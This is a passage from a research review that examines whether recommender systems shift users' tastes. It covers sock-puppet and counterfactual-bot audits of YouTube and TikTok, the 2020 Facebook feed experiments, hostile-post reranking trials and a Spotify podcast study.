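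Simulated users built on language models need the same test. Unlike a stylised user, such a user can read a film description and give a believable reason for choosing the film. But neither a believable reason nor a match with logged choices would show that the simulated tastes change as real ones do. A match with a well-known public dataset such as MovieLens needs extra care, because the model's training data may have included the dataset or discussions of the same films.

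### The log that would settle it

A platform could avoid most of these problems by showing two groups of users the same test slate. Suppose it assigns users to the groups at random and shows one group more of topic A for a year. From time to time, it also shows everyone the test slate, which ignores their history and has half its items about topic A, with all items in random order. The platform records every slate, including each item's position and whether it appeared on the screen.

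Suppose that at the end of the year, people in the first group choose topic A from the test slates 60% of the time, and people in the second group 55% of the time. Both groups saw identical slates, so we can tell that they now respond differently without using a choice model. A World Cup or a new button would have affected both groups, so it would not explain the difference. The recommender may have learned about each person during the year, but it did not choose the test slates. Repeating the test after the extra exposure had stopped would show whether the difference lasted.

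Such a test wouldn't need to be very large by a platform's standards. With one test choice per person and the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, it would need about 1,500 people per group to detect a difference of five percentage points. To detect a difference of one point, it would need about 39,000 per group, close to the size of the groups in the Facebook experiment.

People who leave would still make the comparison uncertain. Suppose 10% of the first group quit during the year, while nobody in the second group did, and the 60% describes only those who stayed. The figure for the whole first group could then be anywhere from 54%, if none of the people who quit would have chosen topic A, to 64%, if all of them would have. The second group's 55% is in that range, so the apparent drift could come entirely from who left. The platform would have to keep departures low, or persuade some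 of the people who quit to come back for one more test slate.

Piki's logs contain some of the data needed to measure drift. They record whether each song came from a personalised algorithm or from one that ignored the user's history, and users must rate every clip, so they can't skip those that don't interest them. But the "random" category covers any algorithm that doesn't use individual data, which would include a list of the most popular songs. Some users also earn small payments for rating, which gives them a reason to rate songs without considering them. Carroll and colleagues' network learned tastes from logs with plenty of random variation, but those logs came from simulated users.

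Outside researchers mostly depend on companies for anything larger. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from very large platforms to study systemic risks in the EU. These requests could provide the missing slates and long histories, but not random assignment where none took place. The most useful data to request may therefore be the records of experiments that platforms have already run for their own purposes, along with what participants chose in the following months.

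## Whether following video recommendations leads to more extreme content

Researchers who can't get a platform's logs can create their own with a sock-puppet audit, in which automated accounts use the platform and record every set of recommendations. The researchers also know exactly what each account had watched beforehand. Most of these audits concern politics on YouTube and TikTok, and they test whether someone who keeps following recommendations ends up seeing more extreme videos.

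### How a sock-puppet audit works

An audit usually begins with training, when a program opens a new account or browser and watches videos of a chosen kind to build a viewing history. The program then follows a rule for what to click, such as always playing the top recommendation, and saves the recommendations at each step. Researchers score the videos, for instance from politically left to right, and compare early recommendations with later ones or compare recommendations between accounts with different training.

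The rule an audit account follows when clicking is a choice model. An account that always plays the top recommendation simulates a user who attends only to an item's position, and one that picks at random simulates a user with β = 0, who ignores taste. Audits and drift simulations both use artificial users, but an audit exposes them to the real recommender instead of an artificial one.

The rule for choosing items can determine the result. In Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' simulation, centrist users encountered increasingly extreme items only if they chose at random. Most audit accounts also have no preferences to update, so audits that use them can detect changes in recommendations but not preference drift.

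### 100,000 accounts on YouTube

In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues trained 100,000 accounts to represent five political positions, from very left to very right. Each account watched 100 videos from its assigned position for 30 seconds each. The accounts weren't signed in to Google, so YouTube personalised their recommendations through browser cookies. The researchers saved each account's homepage, then started from one of the training videos and followed the "up next" recommendation for 20 steps.

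To place a video politically, the researchers looked at who had shared it on Twitter:

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

R is the number of prominent right-wing accounts those people followed, and L is the number of prominent left-wing ones. If they followed 30 on the right and 10 on the left, the video's slant is 0.5. Haroon and colleagues call a video very right if its slant is at least 0.6 and very left if it is below −0.6.

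Homepage recommendations clearly reflected the accounts' training. The top recommendation was a very-right video for 65.5% of very-right accounts and a very-left video for 58.0% of very-left accounts. Across the first eight recommendations, the figures were 48.0% and 33.6%. Accounts trained on centrist videos got a right or very-right top recommendation 44% of the time and a centrist one only 30%.

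The effect of following the trail depended on the measure.

| Measure | Near the start | Further along |
|---|---|---|
| Very-right share of videos for very-right accounts, relative to the start | 1.7 times after 1 step | About 1.4 times after 20 steps |
| Average slant of the very-right videos that very-right accounts watched | +0.77 | +0.79 after 20 steps |
| Average slant of the very-left videos that very-left accounts watched | −0.75 | −0.79 after 20 steps |
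| Share of recommendations from "problematic" channels, all accounts | 1.2% after 1 step | 2.5% after 10 steps |

Very-right accounts got more very-right videos than at the start, but the share was higher after one step than after 20, which doesn't fit a steady move toward more extreme content. Very-left accounts saw no lasting increase in very-left videos.

The changes in slant are tiny, but large ones are impossible because the measure covers only videos that were already very right or very left, and the very-right ones all have slants between 0.6 and 1. An account that moved from moderate to very-right videos would barely affect the measure.

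The increase in problematic channels is better evidence of a trail toward worse material, but the list of 4,150 channels is broad and includes socialist and religious conservative channels as well as QAnon and white nationalist ones. On average, 36.1% of accounts were recommended at least one video from these channels. Each account collected about 80 recommendations along the trail, so a rate of around 1% is enough to produce that figure. Political training made only a modest difference. Problematic channels made up 1.4% of all recommendations to very-right accounts and 1.0% of those to centrist accounts.

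Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that their accounts always followed the up-next recommendation, so the audit measures what would happen to people who did the same.

### Real people, assigned clicks

An account trained on 100 political videos has a much stranger viewing history than most people's accounts do. Brown and colleagues (2022) therefore used real histories, in work summarised in Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*. In autumn 2020, they asked 527 YouTube users to install a browser plug-in and start from one of 25 videos. Each user then had to click on the recommendation in a fixed position, such as the third, for 20 steps. Users saw the recommendations YouTube gave them but did not choose which ones to follow.

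By the end, liberals and conservatives were getting recommendations that leaned slightly toward their own side but overlapped a great deal. The range of views in the recommendations narrowed minimally. Brown and colleagues also looked for individual rabbit holes, which they defined as recommendations more extreme than 95% of all those in the study and confined to a narrow range. They found them for 14 of the 527 participants, or about 3%. With so few cases, the true rate among similar users could plausibly be between 1.6% and 4.4%.

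Recommendations also moved somewhat to the right for users of all political leanings, and this shift was much larger than the difference between liberals and conservatives. The study can't establish whether YouTube favoured conservative videos or its catalogue simply contained more of them.

Haroon and colleagues also found a rightward lean, but a 2023 study by a team that audits platforms found that YouTube's political recommendations in the United States leaned left. The team describes this result in a later post, *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*. The direction of any political bias on YouTube is therefore unsettled, and it may have changed between studies.

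### Bots that copy a real person

None of this reveals whether people would have watched less extreme videos by choosing for themselves. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), compared the two directly. A counterfactual bot is an automated account that first copies a real user's history and then follows only recommendations. The experiment had four steps:

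1. The researchers began with 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing Nielsen had recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. From the 4,583 who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos, they took 24,871 stretches of 120 consecutive videos. They chose 125 of these histories, 32 of them almost entirely centrist and 93 with low, medium or high amounts of far-right viewing. Only about 1% of the stretches were of the far-right kind, so the sample deliberately contains far too many of them.
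2. Four bots, all signed in to Google accounts, watched the first 60 videos of a history in order. YouTube then had the same record for all four.
3. One bot went on to watch the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed recommendations for 60 videos: one played the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and one picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage.
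4. The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel and subtracted each recommendation-following bot's score from that of the bot on the real person's path. A positive gap meant that the person's own path was further to the right.

The experiment ran in early 2023 and was repeated two or three times for most histories. For centrist histories, the four bots watched similar material, with an effect size below 0.2, according to the 2023 preprint. For far-right histories, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the people they had copied, and the gap was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers.

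In the study's regression, each far-right video in the copied history widened the gap by about 0.003 for the bot that played the top sidebar video, and each centrist one narrowed it by about 0.001. Replacing 20 centrist videos with 20 far-right ones would therefore widen the gap by about 0.08, which is one standard deviation of the partisan score. The gap did not grow or shrink over the 60 videos, so these trails show no sign of a gradual move toward more extreme content. The regression explains only 3% to 7% of the variation in the gap, so it is a poor guide to any one video or viewer.

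The pattern was similar for far-left viewers. It also held when the bots for the heaviest far-right viewers subscribed to the three channels those viewers watched most.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also examined people who had just watched a burst of far-right videos. These people went on to watch more partisan material than bots that followed recommendations from the same point. The researchers conclude that such a burst signals a change in the person's preferences. It could equally reflect a passing interest, such as following a news story for a day, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

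### How quickly recommendations adjust

A second experiment measured forgetting time, the number of videos someone must watch after changing their viewing habits before their recommendations look like those of a person without the old history. Bots copied 44 far-right viewing histories for either 30 or 120 videos, then switched to a centrist viewer's path.

About 30 videos after the bot switched to centrist content, the sidebar was nearly free of far-right recommendations, regardless of the bot's starting history. The homepage was neutral on average by about the same point, but a few far-right videos still appeared there 90 videos after the switch. The homepage also took longer to return to moderate content when the bot had a longer far-right history. The sidebar and homepage probably differ because sidebar recommendations depend heavily on the video being watched, while homepage recommendations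 depend only on the person's history.

This is fairly good news for someone who has lost interest in far-right videos, but they have to watch other things before the recommendations change. If someone wants to stop but keeps clicking on the old recommendations, YouTube would have no change in viewing history to adjust to.

The bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues accept that a slower experiment might have turned out differently. The original histories also came only from desktop computers.

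### What the bots are compared with

The counterfactual bots measure the difference between what a person with a given viewing history went on to watch and what they would have watched by following recommendations from that point. They don't measure the effect of having a recommender versus having none, because the real person had been using one throughout.

Comparing a user with a bot that follows recommendations can make a recommender appear to moderate the user's viewing even when it has made that viewing more extreme. Suppose 40% of the videos a man watches are far-right and 20% of his recommendations are. A bot that copies his history and then follows recommendations will watch half as much far-right video as he does. But if he found some of his far-right videos through recommendations, and would have watched only 30% on a YouTube without them, the recommender has raised his far-right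 viewing by ten percentage points. This is realistic, since more than a third of far-right views in the earlier Nielsen panel study came from another YouTube video.

Like the browsing panels, the comparison can't show where a taste came from. Apart from chance, two people with identical histories would have the same gap even if one held far-right views before using YouTube and the other acquired them from its recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the period after YouTube changed its recommender in 2019, a change YouTube said cut watch time for borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. Someone whose tastes formed earlier could still be in their sample.

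Much of the apparent conflict with Haroon and colleagues comes from the choice of baseline. Their very-right accounts had watched only very-right videos, yet just 48% of the first eight recommendations on their homepages were very right. Those recommendations were moderate compared with the accounts' own history, but heavily tilted to the right compared with what centrist accounts received. Only the comparison with a person's own viewing is relevant to whether the recommender is pushing that person toward more extreme content.

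Haroon and colleagues used signed-out accounts that watched each training video for 30 seconds, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues used signed-in accounts that watched each video for half as long as the real person had, up to a limit. The preprint reports that recommendations related differently to watch history when accounts were signed out, which is one reason the researchers used signed-in accounts.

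### How far the details of an audit matter

In *Auditing the audits*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024) tested how much such details can affect a result. They built a simulated version of Twitter, trained it on likes and retweets donated by volunteers, and generated feeds for 6,363 real French accounts over two weeks in March 2023. One type of feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and the other showed the newest first. This let them run a simulated audit on a platform whose workings they knew.

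Audit accounts often follow far fewer people than real users do. In the simulation, this understated how much older posts were in the engagement feed than in the chronological feed. They were typically 1.7 times as old for accounts that followed between 10 and 100 others, but nearly six times as old for accounts that followed a realistic number. Short sessions overstated the effect of engagement ranking on the variety of authors, which fell by 40% in the top ten posts but by 30% in realistic sessions.

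Averages across users could also mislead. Engagement ranking appeared biased toward the far right mostly because it showed people politicians they already agreed with. Over the whole population, it showed posts by far-right members of parliament 70% more often than the chronological feed did, but far-left users saw 42% more posts from communist members and 31% fewer from centrist ones. One exception was that far-left users also saw more from some far-right politicians, apparently because both were hostile to elites.

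Bouchaud and Ramaciotti ran their test on a simulated platform that resembles Twitter more than YouTube, and their recommender doesn't learn from what users do during the two weeks. The size of these errors may be quite different in a video audit. Their results still give good reason to distrust audits that report one average from one kind of account, and to give more weight to audits that copy real histories.

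### Short videos

On YouTube's main site, viewers usually pick the next video from a list. On TikTok's "For You" feed and on YouTube Shorts, the platform chooses the next video, and viewers can only keep watching, skip it or react to it. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) call this "indirect" agency in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*. An account that watches whatever comes next therefore imitates a real user more closely on TikTok than on YouTube's main site. But real viewers still influence the feed by how long they watch, and auditors have to make up a rule for how long their accounts watch.

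Ibrahim and colleagues completed 323 runs between April and November 2024 for *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (*Nature*, 2026). In each partisan run, an account spent a day watching up to 400 videos favourable to one party, then watched its feed for six days. Accounts trained on Republican videos got about 11.8% more recommendations matching their party than accounts trained on Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more recommendations from the opposing side. Differences in likes, views and followers did not explain the gap. The researchers could classify only videos with English transcripts, which were 23% of the distinct videos recommended.

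That audit measured which party the recommendations favoured, not how extreme they were. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at change over time. They ran 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026, and used a language model to decide how each account should respond to a video. If a video matched the account's assigned interest and opinion, the account watched it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise, the account skipped it after a second or two.

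The researchers trained one group of 32 accounts only on divisive topics, with eight accounts per topic. Over 15 days, the accounts for US politics encountered 5,117 videos on their topic, compared with 735 for flat-earth theories, 126 for vaccines and only 6 for climate change. Cooking videos gradually took over the feeds for the other three topics. In the political feeds, the balance between politics and cooking stayed roughly stable, and accounts mostly kept getting videos from the political side they had started with.

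TikTok recommended cooking videos because Pecher and colleagues had set these accounts to watch, like and bookmark every one they came across, as a neutral comparison. TikTok had plenty of cooking videos, so the accounts gave it far more evidence of an interest in cooking than in vaccines. Real people with no interest in cooking might have seen more about vaccines, or they might have seen dance videos instead. The popularity of cooking can't explain everything, though, because hashtags about vaccines and US politics were similarly popular and TikTok treated the two topics very differently.

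In January 2026, four more accounts watched videos from both sides of US politics. Their recommendations favoured left-leaning videos and moved slightly further that way, from about −0.7 to −0.8 on a scale where −1 means every political video leaned left. The 2024 audit had found an advantage for Republican content. This difference is a good reason not to treat either result as a lasting property of the platform. It doesn't prove that TikTok changed its ranking, because the two audits used different accounts and measures, and Pecher and colleagues note that political events at the time may have affected their result.

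Whether TikTok recommends political videos can depend on how an account behaves. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts that passively watched election videos from one side did not get meaningfully political recommendations, and the researchers added searching to the training. In 2024, however, Ibrahim and colleagues' accounts developed partisan feeds just from watching videos. The number of videos, the date or some other detail could explain the difference.

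Audits of YouTube Shorts have found recommendations moving away from politics. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) started from videos about the South China Sea and an election in Taiwan. After a single step, the recommendations became much less relevant to those topics and shifted to entertainment and other non-political videos. *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (Cakmak and Agarwal, 2025) compared still images from the videos and also found consistent shifts in content along chains of recommendations. Both studies call this change in recommendations "drift".

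These results don't rule out movement toward more extreme content on short-video platforms in general. Pecher and colleagues cite an earlier study in which TikTok moved accounts toward far-right content that they had not sought out. The recent audits also mostly measured topic or political side, so they would miss a feed that became angrier or more conspiratorial while staying on the same topic and side.

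### What audits can check in a simulation

Audits can test how a drift simulation models the recommender. A simulated recommender might give equal weight to everything a user has watched. After 120 far-right videos and then 30 centrist ones, it would still recommend mostly far-right videos, because they make up 80% of the history. YouTube's sidebar in early 2023 had almost stopped doing so by that point. A simulation of that sidebar would need to give much more weight to recent viewing, while a simulation of the homepage would need to discount older viewing more slowly.

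In Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' simulation, the far-right share of recommendations rose by about 30% over 20 steps for users who started from a far-right item and chose at random. On YouTube, Haroon and colleagues' very-right accounts saw a 37% rise in very-right videos, also over 20 steps. The match is probably luck, because the two studies used different clicking rules and the simulated catalogue was invented. Researchers could make a proper comparison by using the same clicking rule and starting shares in a simulation and on a platform.

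The recommendations measured on YouTube can even shift a viewer's taste in the opposite direction from what a simulation predicts. If 40% of what a man watches is far-right but only 20% of his recommendations are, then watching just the recommendations would move his taste toward the centre under the mere-exposure rule. A simulation that combines mere exposure with a policy that pushes partisans outward therefore doesn't describe the YouTube of early 2023, at least for the heavy far-right viewers in the counterfactual-bot study. It might still describe YouTube before 2019, but nobody can now audit the recommendations from that period.

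Audits can't test a simulation's assumptions about how people choose videos (the choice model) or how their tastes change (the update rule). Automated accounts have no tastes to change, and the real people in Brown and colleagues' study were not allowed to make their own choices. Testing the choice model requires records of what people pick from the recommendations they see, which Chen and colleagues collected with their browser extension.

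Researchers could partly address this by running a simulation's stylised users on the real platform. Pecher and colleagues' accounts already choose videos according to a fixed interest, and a researcher could let that interest strengthen by a fraction η with each matching video and weaken with each of the others. Running the accounts with several values of η would show how slowly tastes would have to change for the real recommender to have little effect on them. To find the most realistic value, researchers would still need to change what real people see and measure how their tastes change.

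## Whether changing a feed changes what people do and think

A feed experiment is a randomised trial that changes which posts or videos real people see, or the order they appear in. Researchers assign the feeds at random, so if the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the feed is the cause. Browsing panels and audits can't establish causation. However, researchers designed most of the large feed experiments to measure political attitudes, whereas drift simulations usually model tastes.

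### Two Facebook experiments in 2020

Academics and Meta staff ran a series of experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the November 2020 US presidential election. The lead academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

One experiment replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones, which showed the newest posts first. It ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and involved about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* that people with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms. They also saw more political and untrustworthy content, and less uncivil content on Facebook. After three months, they did not differ significantly from users who kept the ranked feed in political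 knowledge, views on issues or affective polarization, which is the gap between a person's warmth toward their own political side and toward the other side.

The other experiment ran on the same dates and is reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023). It kept the ranked feed but changed the ranking. A Facebook classifier estimated each user's politics on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and the researchers scored pages and groups by their audiences. For about half of the 23,377 users, the researchers lowered the ranking of everything from friends, pages and groups on the user's own side, whether or not it was political.

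| What users saw | Usual feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 267 | 255 |
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| From sources on the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| From sources on neither side | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Uncivil posts | 3.15% | 2.81% |
| From repeat sources of misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% |

Nyhan and colleagues measured eight attitudes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims, and found no measurable effect on any of them. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations (SD) is a tenth of the typical spread between people. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more. The eighth, 0.056 SD, suggested that people voted and judged candidates more in line with their ideology, the opposite of what critics of echo chambers would predict. None of the 272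 subgroup estimates was statistically significant either.

One result is closer to a measure of taste than the survey answers are. People with the changed feed engaged less with like-minded posts in total because they saw fewer of them, but they were more likely to engage with each one they saw. Their rate of commenting and resharing rose by 0.13 SD. Under the mere-exposure rule, the rate should have fallen, because seeing fewer of these posts would weaken people's liking for them. But the ranking could have caused the rise without any change in taste, if only the most appealing like-minded posts still reached people's feeds.

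Nyhan and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lack of an effect on attitudes. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median American user saw on Facebook, so even a large change to the feed only slightly changed the political material people encountered overall. The experiment also couldn't undo years of earlier use. And for ethical reasons, the researchers reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it, which might have had a stronger effect.

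Neil Malhotra, who worked on both experiments, suggests in Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* that people who find a feed less engaging may turn to cable television or other sites, where they could see polarizing material. That might have happened with the chronological feed, since people used the platforms much less. It is a weaker explanation for the like-minded experiment, because time on Facebook hardly changed and participants reported no sizeable change in the like-minded media they used elsewhere.

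### Facebook's ranking changed during the study

Both experiments used people on the ordinary Facebook feed as the comparison group, but Meta changed that feed during the experiments. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. The paper by Guess and colleagues did not mention these changes.

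Guess and colleagues reported that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% from the election until early March 2021. If a drop of that size affected the ranked feed throughout the experiment, then without it the feed's untrustworthy share would have been about 22% lower than the chronological feed's, not 41%. This correction may be too large, because 40 of the experiment's 91 days came before the election and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. It may instead be too small, because a surge of election misinformation could have hidden part of the drop.

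Guess and colleagues replied in a letter that *Science* published alongside the criticism in 2024. They had already written in their original paper that a different ranking system might have given different results, and Malhotra says the findings apply only to the algorithms of autumn 2020. According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely.

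The criticism is mainly about what people saw, but it also limits what the attitude results can show. For more than half of the experiment, Guess and colleagues were comparing a chronological feed with a ranked feed that Meta had temporarily cleaned up. If the usual ranked feed polarizes people more than the cleaned-up one did, the experiment would have understated the effect of switching from the usual feed to a chronological one. This is less of a problem for the like-minded experiment because both groups had ranked feeds and the emergency changes probably affected them in much the same way, but its result still describes a feed that Facebook ran for only a few months.

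### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Outside researchers can build their own platform to avoid studying one that keeps changing. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) made a site that looked like YouTube and offered real YouTube videos. They recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments, one about gun control in 2021 and three about the minimum wage in 2022 and 2024.

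In the first three experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose each next one from four recommendations, seeing up to five videos in total. Balanced recommendations offered two videos from each side. Slanted ones offered three from the same side as the video just watched and one from the other. Liberals and conservatives began with a video from their own side, while moderates began with one from a randomly chosen side. The average session lasted about 23 minutes.

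Compared with balanced recommendations, slanted ones raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12 points. In one experiment, moderates who began with a liberal video watched for 7.3 minutes longer when the recommendations were slanted.

Opinions on the issue mostly did not change. Liu and colleagues scored them from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and the smallest effect each experiment could reliably detect was between 0.02 and 0.04. On a five-point scale, an effect of 0.04 equals 16% of people moving one step in the same direction on every question. The two exceptions were both in the largest of the three samples, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who began with a conservative video 0.05 to the right.

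These limits are small for a single sitting, but the difference in treatment was small too. Participants chose at most four videos each, so a difference of 6 to 12 percentage points is a quarter to a half of one video. One more liberal video every two to four sessions would not be expected to change someone's mind about the minimum wage. The slant of the recommendations also depended only on the last video, whereas YouTube's homepage uses far more of a person's viewing history. In the experiment, a liberal who picked one conservative video would next get mostly conservative recommendations.

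Other comparisons in the same research involved larger differences in what people saw. Among moderates who got slanted recommendations, those who began with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who began with a liberal one. Some of these estimates were two or three times the smallest detectable effect of the recommendations, so the surveys could detect persuasion. In the fourth experiment, 1,032 participants watched fixed sequences of videos that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme. Moderates moved toward the side they watched, but it made no detectable difference whether the videos became more extreme. This is fairly direct evidence against a quick rabbit-hole effect on minimum-wage opinions, although we can infer little from it about someone who spends a year watching videos on a subject they knew nothing about.

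Liu and colleagues defend the length of their sessions by comparing it with other persuasion experiments published in the same journal, where the median exposure was 101 seconds. They also accept that they cannot rule out effects from long exposure or on a small, susceptible group.

### Changing YouTube's recommendations from the viewer's side

In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) changed real users' YouTube recommendations without the company's help. Between November 2022 and January 2023, 2,142 frequent users signed up for a four-week experiment that used a browser extension. The main analysis covers the 1,188 who watched enough videos.

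The first week was a baseline. For the next two weeks, the extension changed one group's viewing history by playing a news video in a hidden tab every ten minutes while the browser was open. Of every four videos, two came from centrist outlets, one from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. A second group saw banners about the benefits of following the news, with a button that led to YouTube's news section. A third group saw no changes to YouTube.

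The banners had no detectable effect on how much news people watched, and only 12.7% of the banner group clicked the button. One likely reason is that participants already agreed strongly that following the news was important. The hidden videos worked much better, with that group watching about one more news video per active day than the third group during the two treatment weeks.

The shares below come from the group with hidden videos. The last row is the odds that a watched video was news divided by the odds that a recommended video was news, the same calculation used earlier for platform logs.

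| | Week 1, before | Weeks 2 and 3, treatment | Week 4, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| News among recommendations | 7.9% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| News among videos watched | 4.5% | 18.7% | 8.7% |
| Watched odds ÷ recommended odds | 0.55 | 1.17 | 0.41 |

In week 4, news still made up nearly twice as large a share of people's viewing as at the start, but YouTube was also recommending more than twice as much of it. In week 1, the news share of people's viewing was 0.55 times the news share of their recommendations. At that ratio, they would have watched about 11% news in week 4, more than the 8.7% they actually watched. The recommendations are therefore enough to explain the increase, and there is no sign that the treatment left people with a stronger taste for news.

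This calculation is rough because it uses group averages and because people also reach videos through searches and subscriptions. For most participants, week 4 fell at Christmas or New Year, when there is less news and people may prefer other things.

Yu and colleagues also compared the two directions of the feedback loop. They used the share of news among one day's recommendations to predict its share among videos watched the next day, and then did the reverse. A one-percentage-point increase in recommended news was associated with 0.16 points more news watched the next day, while a one-point increase in news watched was associated with only 0.02 points more news recommended the next day. They conclude that recommendations influence viewing more strongly than viewing influences recommendations.

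The direction of this result is plausible, but the eightfold difference may come partly from noise. Participants saw about 52 recommendations for every video they watched. If someone watches two videos in a day, the news share of their viewing can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is a poor measure of their interest in news. The news share of their recommendations that day is much steadier. A noisy measure usually predicts less well than a steady one, even when the underlying influence is just as strong. YouTube also bases its recommendations on more than the previous day's viewing, so a person's influence on them may build up over weeks but look weak from one day to the next.

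The recommendations became more politically mixed as well. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the average slant of what YouTube recommended to very conservative users fell from 0.35 before the treatment to 0.24 afterwards, and the slant of what they watched fell from 0.59 to 0.46. These users still chose videos further to the right than those YouTube recommended. Watching more news had no detectable effect on political participation, the accuracy of people's beliefs or affective polarization.

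### Moving hostile posts up or down

Experiments that target hostile political posts have had more effect on feelings. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) for a ten-day experiment, described in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) and published in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. A browser extension used a language model to identify posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility toward the other party, then moved them up or down the feed as people browsed.

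People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer toward the other party, by about 2.1 degrees on a feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks people to rate their warmth toward a group from 0 to 100. Those who saw more of the posts felt colder toward the other party. Seeing the posts also made people sadder and angrier straight away.

A larger experiment followed in the next US election. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, changed the feeds of desktop users on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. They assigned 9,386 people to the usual ranking or to one of five alternatives:

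- one moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning;
- one did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and other hostile posts;
- one replaced some political posts with posts that challenged stereotypes of each party;
- one replaced some political posts with posts likely to appeal to both parties;
- one added news from credible sources across the political spectrum.

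Together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees. That is small on a 100-degree scale, but Stray and colleagues note that the gap has grown by an average of only 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades. Time spent rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X and fell by 0.37 on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit. People also reported slightly fewer positive experiences on the platforms. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence.

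The polarization result deserves some caution because it was one of ten main outcomes and the final survey received only 3,739 responses. But it doesn't contradict the results from 2020. Nyhan and colleagues ruled out effects of 0.12 SD or more, so their experiment could have missed a real effect of 0.027 SD.

Moving hostile posts is also likely to have more effect than switching to chronological order, because chronological order changes many things at once and some of the changes may cancel out. On Facebook in 2020, it showed people more political and untrustworthy content, which could make them more hostile, but less uncivil content, which could make them less so. Reducing like-minded content didn't target hostility well either, since it removed about 51 like-minded posts a day from the average feed but only about one uncivil post. Piccardi and colleagues moved the posts most likely to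 affect how people feel about the other party and mostly left the rest alone. Stray and colleagues report that a separate experiment, which switched X users between ranked and chronological feeds, also found no change in affective polarization.

Better targeting may not be the whole explanation, because the experiments also used different platforms, years and participants. The five rankings in the 2024 experiment are slightly easier to compare because they ran at the same time. Moving constructive posts up did not significantly reduce polarization by itself, but moving them up while moving hostile posts down did. However, that difference could easily be luck, because the effect was small and each group had about 1,300 to 1,400 people. The ranking that added news also significantly reduced polarization, without removing any hostile posts.

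### Podcast recommendations on Spotify

Drift may be unusually hard to find in politics, because many people's political views are settled before they open an app. Podcasts were newer to many Spotify users, and most are not about politics. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), by David Holtz and colleagues, reports an experiment with a row called "Podcasts to try" on the app's home screen. Spotify filled the row with podcasts matched to each person's music listening for one group, and with podcasts popular among people of a similar demographic background for the other.

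Personalised recommendations increased podcast streams by about 29%. They also reduced the diversity of each person's podcast listening by about 12%, while diversity across all users rose by about 6% as people's listening became less alike.

Lee and Hosanagar found the reverse on a retail site, where recommendations broadened each person's purchases but concentrated purchases overall. The difference may be partly due to the baseline. Spotify gave both groups recommendations, and the comparison group saw popular podcasts, which tend to cover a mix of subjects and to be the same for everyone. Matching podcasts to a person's music would narrow the mix and spread listeners over more shows. A simulation that reproduced only the retail result, as Barlacchi and colleagues' 2025 framework did, would therefore predict Spotify's result poorly unless it also simulated the two kinds of recommendation.

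The experiment also changed listening in parts of the app outside the "Podcasts to try" row. Holtz and colleagues take this as a sign that personalised recommendations can affect what people later choose for themselves. That is closer to preference drift than a click on the row, but it could happen without any change in taste. For example, someone who already liked true crime but had no show to listen to might discover one through the row, follow it and later play new episodes from their library.

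### Matching the experiments to a simulation

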